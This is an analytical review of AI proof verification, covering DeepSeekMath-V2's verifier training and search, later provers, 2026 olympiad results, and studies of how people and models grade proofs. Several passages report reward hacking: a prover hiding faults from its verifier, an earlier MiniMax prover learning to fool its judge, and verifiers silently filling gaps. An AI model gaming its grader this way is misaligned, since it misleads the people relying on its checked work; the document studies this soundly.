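The procedure works very well for a fault that the verifier finds in only 20% of its analyses. Labels based on 16 analyses are nearly always right about such a fault, so the verifier can train on them and learn to find it most of the time in a single analysis. This is how extra verification is supposed to maintain the generation-verification gap as the generator improves.

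The 2% fault is more troublesome. With 16 analyses, about 95% of the automatically labelled proofs with this fault get the wrong label, and the verifier then learns to accept them. Quadrupling the number of analyses helps a lot, but not when the verifier can't detect a fault at all, because a proof with such a fault always gets the label 1. Human labellers could correct these cases, but people did no labelling in the last two rounds.

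### Where effort enters

DeepSeek started from the premise that the effort needed to find a fault in a proof measures the proof's quality, but the generator's reward doesn't measure that effort. The reward is the verifier's score, and a fault that the verifier would find in one analysis out of sixty lowers the score just as much, when found, as one that it always finds.

When the reward is averaged over many analyses, however, a hard-to-find fault lowers it far less than an obvious one, because most analyses miss it. The reward therefore does depend on how much effort it takes to find a fault, so the prover can raise its reward by hiding a fault as well as by fixing it.

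When labelling proofs, the team spends effort looking for faults, but the label doesn't record how much effort it took to find them. Two confirmed zeros among 64 analyses give the same label as 64 confirmed zeros. The labelling relies only on the weaker observation that a proof is more likely to be valid if a lot of checking finds nothing wrong. DeepSeek uses effort as a measure of quality only in the search it ran after training, which ranks flawed proofs by how often the verifier objects to them. A proof with a serious but hidden fault can therefore rank above one with a minor but obvious fault.

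### Searching with 64 proofs and 64 checks

For the hardest problems, a single attempt of at most 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) was often too short. The generator could tell that its proof was incomplete but had no room left to repair it. The team therefore ran a search, with the final generator doing all the writing and all the checking:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and analyses each one 64 times.
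2. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults.
3. The model writes a new proof from each pairing, and the new proofs join the pool.
4. This repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until some proof passes all 64 of its checks.

Dang and colleagues put the maximum at about 64,000 model calls and 8 billion tokens per problem, or roughly $3,000. That matches 64 new proofs per round, each checked 64 times, for 16 rounds. DeepSeek's description could also mean 512 new proofs per round, eight for each one kept, which would make the maximum about eight times higher. Runs on easier problems stop early and cost much less.

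Passing 64 checks is a demanding test for one proof, but a search gives many flawed proofs a chance to pass. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of catching a certain kind of flaw. A proof with that flaw passes all 64 checks about once in 850 tries. If the search tries 1,088 such proofs (the first 64 and 64 more in each of 16 rounds), the chance that at least one passes is 72%. This would be a serious problem on a question the model can't solve, because the search stops at the first proof to pass.

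It doesn't seem to have happened much. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, they say the model "typically" identified the genuine faults in its own proofs, but they don't report how often it failed to.

### Results, and who graded them

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | DeepSeek's own verifier |
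| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times | DeepSeek's own verifier |
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of the points | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, 73.8% | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 problems and one with minor errors, 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think (IMO Gold) on the basic half, slightly behind on the advanced half | Experts |

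The best human score on the 2024 Putnam was 90. Dang and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench and Deep Think scored 65%.

The results graded by DeepSeek's own verifier are weak evidence, because the generator was trained to score well with earlier versions of that verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not. On the Shortlist problems, the model revised its proofs in response to its own assessments, which it had learned to make from the verifier. The rising scores therefore show that the revised proofs better met the verifier's criteria. The proofs may well have improved too, but confirming that would have required human graders.

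The contest results are much stronger evidence. Experts gave full marks to 20 proofs, across three contests, from a search that relied only on the model's own checking. That is hard to explain unless the checking was good at this level. The sample is still small, though. Even if no flawed proof passed all 64 checks, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with an error rate as high as about one in seven. DeepSeek also recruited the experts, at least for IMO-ProofBench. The rival systems' scores on that benchmark came from Google's own benchmark paper.

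The training data may also have included some of the test problems, though this is a small worry. The 17,503 problems came from a site that posts nearly every major contest, and the paper doesn't mention removing the ones used for testing. A leak would matter less than in ordinary training, because the model learned from scores on its own attempts and not from published solutions.

### The missing comparisons

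The loop worked on olympiad problems, a considerable achievement for a method that uses no reference solutions. It is much less clear which part of the loop was responsible. DeepSeek could have tested the premise about effort by training one verifier on labels from a single analysis per proof and another on labels from many, training a generator against each, and having experts grade the results. The paper reports no such experiment. It also reports no run with a verifier that stops learning after the first round, and none without the self-assessment reward.

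The paper also never reports the finished verifier's false acceptance rate on expert-graded proofs. False acceptance was the fault the project set out to correct, so readers have to infer the improvement from the generator's performance.

Strong results may not need this kind of training. Dang and colleagues' pipeline, which tries to prove or disprove doubtful lemmas separately, uses general-purpose models without further training. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 87.6% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, at about $9 a problem. With the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, a close relative of DeepSeekMath-V2, it scored 66.7%, against 15.2% for a single call. An automatic grader with reference solutions gave these scores, while experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 its 61.9%, so the five-point difference means little. On this benchmark, though, the pipeline with a general-purpose model did about as well as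 DeepSeek's specialised training and search.

### Replications and later models

DeepSeek released the model but not the training data, so nobody outside the company could rerun the experiment exactly. Three teams have since published provers that use parts of the method.

SU-01 is the most direct test of the verifier. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, trained this much smaller, 30-billion-parameter model with DeepSeekMath-V2 as its judge in the last stage. The judge scored each complete proof 0 or 1. During that stage, the model's score on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1%, while its scores on the basic half and on short-answer problems hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect if training on the judge's scores improved rigour in a way that training on final answers can't.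 But the same stage also trained the model to repair its failed proofs and replayed its rare successes on hard problems, so the gain can't all be attributed to the judge.

Human experts gave SU-01 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 IMO when it used a loop of checking and revision added after training. An automatic grader gave it 21 without the loop. The team also replaced malformed and highly repetitive responses with a fallback answer before passing them to the judge, so that the model couldn't earn rewards by causing grading errors.

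QED-Nano is smaller still, at 4 billion parameters. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, including the incorrect ones. They then used reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B marking each proof from 0 to 7 against a detailed marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had prepared. Marking against a scheme is much easier than DeepSeek's reference-free checking, so QED-Nano provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek's loop works.

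What QED-Nano does offer is a breakdown of where the gains came from, in percent, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader:

| | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| With a search added | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 685B | 57.9 | 60.6 |

On IMO-ProofBench, imitation and search account for practically the whole improvement. Reinforcement learning contributed more on ProofBench, a separate set of contest problems.

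Qu and colleagues also compared search methods. A DeepSeek-style search, which alternates between writing and checking, raised the IMO-ProofBench score from 40.0% to 54.0% and used about 17 times as many tokens as a single attempt. RSA, which feeds summaries of several earlier attempts into the next one, reached 56.9% with about 22 times as many. The difference between the two searches is within the noise, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain from such searches comes from having more attempts to draw on, whether or not a verifier has marked them.

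*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier prover from MiniMax, another Chinese company, learned to fool a single judge, so the company designed the training of MiniMax-M3 to prevent this. Three outside models score each proof, two of them using a marking scheme based on a reference solution, and the lowest score becomes the reward. Unlike DeepSeek's formula, this rule deliberately allows more false rejections to reduce false acceptances.

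They then trained M3 to act as a verifier by imitating the judges. 70% of the reward depends on how well M3's list of errors matches the judges' list, so M3 loses reward for missing an error as well as for inventing one. DeepSeek's meta-verification doesn't penalize missed errors, but this method works only because stronger judges had already listed the errors.

M3 scored 27 of 42 on the 2025 IMO in one attempt and 35 with a search, which stops early only when two different proofs have full marks. An expert review found that every chosen proof with full marks was complete and correct. The reviewers were less pleased with the style, because M3 solved the more routine problems by exhaustive case analysis and missed the central idea. The MiniMax team attributed this to the strict judge, saying the model had learned the most defensible way to argue.

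The three systems differ from DeepSeekMath-V2 in what trained the prover:

| Prover | Judge during training | Marking scheme | Judge keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Its own verifier | No | Yes |
| SU-01 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | No | No |
| QED-Nano | GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | Lowest of three outside judges | For two of the three | No |

None of the three newer projects retrained its judge on the prover's latest proofs. SU-01 supports the claim that a trained, reference-free verifier can be used to train another model to write better proofs. So far, only DeepSeek's own paper supports the claim that more verification can keep such a verifier ahead of an improving generator.

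According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek trained a general model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, partly with proof rewards in the style of DeepSeekMath-V2. Its V4 models followed in 2026. Cline, a coding-tool company, tried them on that year's IMO problems. Its post, *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, reports a gold-medal result at a cost of 12 cents, but the graders were other models.

### Perfect scores at the 2026 IMO

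In July 2026 AI systems scored full marks at the IMO for the first time. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP story, names Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, which was made by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026) gives the cut-off for a gold medal as 29 of 42. The companies received the problems after the human exam and had to answer within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says that the rules banned human help and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that each scored 42, though AFP mentions no official grading of these answers.

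Neither company behind the two Chinese systems has explained in any detail whether its system learned from a trained verifier. van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, gives the fullest account of Xiaohongshu's system. The company put a version of its model inside a refinement loop, a program that wrote proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. van Weelie doesn't specify whether these tools were prompts to a language model, a formal proof checker or ordinary calculation, or whether the model had been trained against a judge of proofs. Xiaohongshu promised a technical report within a week of releasing a related model on August 14, and had not published it by August 17.

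The model's size gives some indication of how much the surrounding program contributed. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in its family. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* (0dev) reports that Huawei's entry was also an agent system, built on the company's openPangu 2.0 Pro model (Xiaoyi is Celia's Chinese name). It credits the system with advances in "tool collaboration".

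Nvidia has published far more about its own 2026 entry, which used two differently trained versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra as verifiers. Of the 2026 systems, it is the clearest example of trained verifiers judging proofs in a human-graded contest. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cut-off and 12 below each of the two systems whose training remains undisclosed.

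## How accurately people and models judge written proofs

Most of the results so far rely on human grades being correct. Experts labelled the proofs that DeepSeek's verifier first learned from, and the IMO's graders judged how good Nvidia's system was. But people misjudge proofs too, so whether 90% agreement with an expert is good depends on how often experts agree with each other.

### Students

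Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking an introductory course on writing proofs. Each student read four short arguments, written by earlier students, for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Only one of the arguments is a proof.

The students' first verdicts were right in 15 of 32 cases, wrong in eight and "unsure" in nine, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. By the end of the interview, 26 verdicts (81%) were right. By then the students had reread all four arguments and answered the interviewer's questions. The interviewer never told them which arguments were correct, but they kept returning to the text in response to the questions, so the final score measures how well they judged the arguments with help.

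One argument misled the eight students more than the others at first. It starts with an n whose square is a multiple of 3, then sets n = 3m and shows that n² = 9m² is a multiple of 3. This assumes the conclusion and proves the converse of the theorem. Only two students rejected it on first reading, and four accepted it. The students generally noticed local slips, such as a misused letter, much more often than faults in the overall logic.

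Two students did point out that the argument proves the converse. They were also the only two who had proved the theorem earlier in the interview. This fits the idea that checking a proof uses some of the same skills as finding one, though two students are very little evidence. One of them also misread a different argument because it reminded her of her own false start.

A reader can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of those six gave a sound mathematical reason.

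### Mathematicians

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students, and tracked their eye movements as they read.

| Argument | Accepted by mathematicians (of 12) | Accepted by students (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3, with several errors | 0 | 9 |
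| Divisibility by 3, proving the converse | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, using a false claim about factors | 0 | 8 |
| Divisibility by 3, by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| Divisibility by 3, with one large step | 5 | 4 |
| The integral of 1/x, by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |

The first three arguments have clear mistakes. The students accepted them about half the time, while the mathematicians rejected them in all 36 judgments. The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three. Five of the 12 rejected the argument by contradiction, the one that Selden and Selden consider a valid proof.

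The students and mathematicians took about the same time overall. Students spent 55% of it looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, and Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out the unstated reasons why one line follows from the last.

Weber's own study shows how mathematicians do this. He asked eight of them to think aloud while judging the Seldens' four arguments and up to four harder ones, all in number theory, which none of them studied. Between them they considered 225 statements. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and couldn't decide on six. The remaining 77 made them hesitate before they accepted them:

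| What settled the doubt | Statements |
|---|---|
| A small proof of the missing step | 15 |
| An informal reason, without the details | 33 |
| One or more examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

Twice, Weber's mathematicians accepted a step after checking a single example. The false step in the proof about 2ⁿ − 1 would pass such a check. Still, all the mathematicians who felt able to judge agreed on six of the eight arguments, so these shortcuts seem to have done little harm in this study.

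The eight mathematicians disagreed mainly about the argument that goes directly from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" in one large step. The step is true because 3 is prime, and all eight knew the theorem that justifies it, but they didn't know whether a student in that course could use the theorem without saying so. Five rejected the argument, all with some reservations.

Larger surveys also suggest that many disagreements are about standards. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians about one calculus argument and found substantial disagreement (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, a difference that careless reading alone is unlikely to explain. Weber and Czocher found a strong consensus among 94 mathematicians that typical proofs were valid, but disagreement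 about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one (*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, 2019). The mathematicians knew that others might not share their view of those two arguments.

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews with nine mathematicians, whose evaluations of identical arguments also depended on whether the supposed author was a student or a fellow mathematician. A model grading a proof usually has no such context, so the marking instructions have to specify how much the proof may leave out.

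### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck and colleagues wrote such instructions for the Open Proof Corpus, which contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 contest problems. Over four weeks, 13 judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. All had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They saw an official solution when there was one. They could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of the proofs. 43% of the proofs were correct.

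Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

> (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented them. The mathematicians in the earlier studies argued about what a proof may omit, but the corpus's guidelines had already settled much of that.

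The true error rate is probably higher than 5%, because both judges can miss the same well-hidden fault and agree on the wrong verdict. If this happened in 4% of the proofs, an overall agreement of 90.4% would mean that each judge is wrong about 9% of the time.

After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the team began showing them o4-mini summaries that listed possible problems without giving a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the summaries swayed them. But two judges who rely on the same summary may be more likely to miss the same fault.

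### Models on the same proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models as judges on 292 proofs from the corpus, 36% of them correct. These are some of the results, as the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label:

| Judge | One pass | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| o3 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
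| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored below the 64% that a judge would get by rejecting every proof. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs about as well as people.

This conclusion holds up fairly well. The human figure of 90.4% is how often two fallible judges agree, and the models' scores also measure agreement with fallible judges. If each human judge is wrong 5% of the time and the model's mistakes are independent of theirs, GPT-5 is wrong about 6% of the time in a single pass and 5% by majority vote. But the human figure comes from a different, larger set of proofs, and the models were scored on only 292, so each of the top scores is uncertain by three or four percentage points.

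The team used reinforcement learning to train a small model, OPC-R1-8B, on the judges' labels. Before training, the model scored 70.7% in one pass. Its final score probably slightly overstates its accuracy, because the training and test proofs came from the same source. It did less well on proofs from other sources, but still beat the model before training. A few thousand human labels can apparently make a small model much better at judging proofs. Most of the models tested judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models.

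Giving the judge a reference solution made surprisingly little difference. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.7 points and o3 gained 2.8, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A reference spares the judge from working out the solution, but it may help less when a candidate proof takes a different route. A judge that only has to say "correct" or "incorrect" also doesn't need to know how far a failed attempt got.

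### Good averages and poor individual marks

Luong and colleagues tested finer judgments with IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench. Human experts had marked each solution from 0 to 7. Models had to sort the solutions into four classes (correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect) without a reference solution or marking scheme. The classes are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time.

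The same team's automatic marker, ProofAutoGrader, looks far better. It is Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and marking guidelines. The team used it to mark 14 models' solutions to the 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench, then compared each model's average mark with the average human experts gave it. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic half of the benchmark and 0.93 on the advanced half.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose an automatic marker's errors are random and independent, and it is typically off by two points on a single proof, which is a serious error on a seven-point scale. Over 30 proofs, the average is typically off by only 2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points, or about 5% of full marks. Human experts gave the models between 2.9% and 65.7% on the advanced half, so an error of that size hardly affects the ranking.

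Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a marker that gives every model one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. One very strong system can also raise the correlation by itself. On the advanced half, Google's Deep Think (IMO Gold) scored 65.7%, while no other model in the comparison scored above 38%. When Luong and colleagues compared 170 of their internal systems, the correlation was still good, at 0.87.

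ProofAutoGrader had more information than the models tested on IMO-GradingBench, and the comparison doesn't show how much the extra information helped. It still sometimes missed errors in the overall logic or marked down correct but unconventional solutions. Luong and colleagues recommend that people check its individual marks.

ProofAutoGrader is therefore useful for a lab that wants to rank its models. Grading errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because it rewards individual proofs. Random errors may average out over a long training run, but if the grader always misses the same kind of mistake in a proof, the generator can learn to make that mistake.

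### How the prompt changes the verdict

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately models give simple verdicts on proofs without reference solutions or marking schemes. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models on expert-graded olympiad proofs from three datasets, including IMO-GradingBench. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

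The smaller models' main weakness was accepting incorrect proofs, an error the paper calls a "false negative". They made this error at a rate that was on average 13.3 points higher than the two frontier models' rate, while the rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent. When each model judged the same proof three times, the share of proofs with three identical verdicts was up to 25 points lower for the smaller models.

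The prompt could affect a verifier's accuracy more than the choice of model, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the prompt. One of the three prompts, which required a strict step-by-step check, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, far more than the 11 points between the best and worst models. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may overlook the part of the proof that justifies that step.

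They then read some of the false acceptances and found two typical failures. In one example, a proof combines inequalities in an invalid way, and the verifier repeats the reasoning and approves it. In another, a proof leaves out part of a case analysis, and the verifier invents the missing argument without reporting the gap.

Weber's mathematicians also supplied missing arguments when they hesitated over a step, which is a normal part of reading a proof when the argument is routine. The verifier's mistake was to supply an essential part of the proof. ChatGPT did something similar when it translated a proof into Lean and corrected a wrong factorisation without mentioning it.

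### Twelve prompts and 140 errors

Naik and colleagues suspected that the smaller models could find most errors with the right instructions. To test this, they took 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using the reference solution and marking scheme. A coding agent, Claude Code, then wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until nearly every error had at least one prompt that exposed it.

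The search produced 12 prompts. In one, the model has to look for counterexamples to every stated lemma. In another, it has to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairing, so the habit of silently fixing gaps helps to expose errors. Together, the prompts found 137 of the 140 errors, though elsewhere the paper gives the number missed as five instead of three. The strictest prompt, in which the model has to assume that the proof is wrong, found only 108 on its own.

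This is good evidence that a blind spot can come from the prompt as well as from the model. But 137 out of 140 overstates how well the prompts would do on new proofs, because the agent revised them on the same 140. Some of the prompts look fitted to particular problems. The lemma prompt, for example, warns about claims that removing an edge splits a tree into balanced parts. The error descriptions are also uncertain, since the researchers checked only 15 by hand. And part of the gain may come from reading each proof 12 times instead of once.

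A verifier also has to accept correct proofs, and some of these prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of the correct ones. The team therefore ran a second search and chose a set of 12 calls for practical use, with one general marking prompt run five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times from 76.8% to 92.0%. The set helped all four smaller models, although the team had tuned it only on GPT-OSS-120B.

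That puts a 35-billion-parameter model at about the level of the frontier models in the comparison. But it needs 12 calls instead of one, so whether it saves money depends on the models' prices.

### Planted errors

In all of these datasets, the mistakes came from the models that wrote the proofs. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues instead added mistakes to reference solutions for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each new solution, they picked a target mark at random and introduced errors that would lower the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 solutions.

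They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two graders who use the same scale. It treats a difference of four points as 16 times as serious as a difference of one:

> kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two graders' marks) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The expected value comes from pairing every mark one grader gave with every mark the other gave. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

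Kappa depends heavily on how spread out the marks are. In the table below, a hypothetical model makes the same errors on two sets of four proofs. In each set, it marks one proof one point too high, another two points too low, and the other two correctly.

| Expert's marks | Model's marks | Average squared difference | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 7, 7 | 0, 1, 7, 5 | 1.25 | 20.5 | 0.94 |
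| 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5, 6, 6, 4 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

Grading errors small enough to let a model clearly separate good proofs from bad ones can make its marks worthless on a set where it has to tell a 5 from a 6. So kappas from different sets of proofs can't be compared directly.

The two experts had a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues treat 0.70 as the lowest acceptable kappa, but they take this value from general educational testing, and it has no special meaning for olympiads. No model reached 0.70 with ordinary prompting, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best kappa was 0.53.

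They give details for four models, using the most common of 16 marks, with the reference solution and marking scheme:

| Model | Kappa | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 |

Three of the four were much too generous, presumably because they missed planted errors or deducted too little for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa was close to the experts', but its root-mean-square error was 2.1 points, about twice the experts' 1.1.

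Most of the models did better with the extra material, but a few smaller ones, including GPT-5-mini, did worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that these smaller models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

### Choosing a mark by defending it

The same team tried to make the models grade more accurately without retraining them. Their method, MABGrader, has a model write a justification for every mark from 0 to 7. The model then repeatedly rates how fair these justifications are, returning most often to marks that look promising or that it has examined least. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed. Like meta-verification, the method relies on the idea that judging a proposed verdict is easier than producing one. But it needs a reference solution, so it can't help with unsolved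 problems.

They also used a program called TROJAN to plant errors automatically. It has Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into a solution to bring it to a target mark, then criticise and revise the result. Experts who re-marked 50 of these solutions largely agreed with the intended marks (kappa = 0.78).

Training on such solutions raised Qwen3.5-9B's kappa from 0.02 to 0.35 when the model had the reference solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it had neither. The training seems to have taught the model to apply a marking scheme, but very little about finding errors on its own. DeepSeek's verifier never saw a reference solution, so its training had to teach this harder skill.

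### Finding the faulty step

A verifier can give a correct verdict or mark without finding the real fault. Naik and colleagues checked for this in two other small models that used the 12 prompts. In about 85% of the cases where these models reported an error, it matched the one GPT-5 Mini had described.

*Hard2Verify* allows a more direct test because human annotators labelled every step of its solutions. In Barkallah and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 mini eventually found most of the faulty steps, but it also flagged steps that the annotators had labelled correct.

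These false alarms add up over a long proof, as the unfilled gaps did in the ProofGap experiment, so a verifier can judge most steps correctly and still reject many correct proofs. It can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, by objecting to a valid step, so AdvancedMathBench compares the verifier's reasons with experts' notes.

### Why the results differ so much

Different marking scales explain much of the apparent disagreement between these studies. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 matched the human verdict on 83.1% of proofs, but it chose the right class for only 54.0% of the solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Similarly, human experts agreed on 90.4% of verdicts in the corpus but on only 58% of exact marks for the planted errors. The proofs also differed, so the scale isn't the only cause.

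Measured accuracy also depends on which proofs are judged. Real olympiad marks cluster near 0 and 7, and a hopeless attempt is easy to reject. Luong and colleagues balanced their four classes, so about a quarter of the solutions in IMO-GradingBench are almost correct. Naik and colleagues counted these as flawed, so their verifiers had to catch small errors in otherwise good proofs. An equally able verifier would probably score higher on the Open Proof Corpus, whose guidelines allowed some minor omissions.

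Planted errors are probably harder to spot than most natural ones. Much of the text comes from a correct solution, so a model that looks for familiar ideas will find them. Random target marks also produce more solutions in the middle of the scale, where graders have to decide how many points to deduct for each error. The planted-error study covers only six problems, and its mistakes are the kind its researchers thought to plant. Its low scores show that models often give the wrong partial marks, but they don't contradict the finding that models can usually tell a correct proof from a failed one.

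All of these experiments predate the strongest current models, for which there is less systematic evidence. The jury of models that marked Nvidia's 2026 IMO proofs came close to the official graders' total, but newer models repeatedly missed the mistake in the paper on the Manin constant conjecture.

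## Whether a model checks better than it proves

To show that a model checks proofs better than it writes them, the same model has to be tested on both tasks, preferably with the same problems. A high score as a judge is not enough. *AdvancedMathBench*, released in July 2026, tests both skills on university mathematics, whereas most of the earlier evidence comes from olympiads.

### Proving and checking university mathematics

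The proving test has 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Each model writes four proofs per problem, and the team trained an automatic verifier to grade them.

The checking test has 888 proofs written by various models. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof and recorded the first fatal error and any minor errors before it. The model being tested must judge whether each proof is valid and list its errors, without seeing a reference solution.

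The team scored the answers in two ways. The first used only the verdicts and measured balanced F1, the harmonic mean that Huang and colleagues also used. The second also used gpt-oss-120b to compare the model's reasons with the experts' notes. A correct rejection then received full credit if the model found every relevant error, three-quarters if it found the main one, and half if its reasons were mostly wrong. The ratings from gpt-oss-120b agreed with human ratings 96.7% of the time.

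These are the results for five of the 11 models, in percent:

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Doctoral problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdicts | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
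| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

When verifiers are also graded on their reasons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores highest, at 65.1. GPT-5.5 scored 64.5 for proving undergraduate problems and 64.9 for checking proofs, but these scores can't be meaningfully compared because guessing earns more credit in checking. A verifier that tossed a coin and invented its reasons would score about 33, because it would get half credit for each flawed proof it happened to reject, while a prover that guessed would score zero.

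The checking test is also harder than ordinary checking. The team had a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview, judge each candidate proof several times, then discarded the proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones that left the model unsure. A verifier sorting a prover's ordinary output would also see many hopeless attempts and many plainly correct proofs, and would presumably do better. The team filtered the problems for difficulty too, which lowers the proving scores, but it applied an additional filter to the proofs to make them hard for verifiers.

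The labels are also strict. A proof counts as flawed even if its only error is a slip in notation, so a verifier that reasonably accepts the proof is marked wrong. In a breakdown of GPT-5.5's mistakes, 11 of its 112 false acceptances were proofs that cited the wrong earlier step for an otherwise correct statement.

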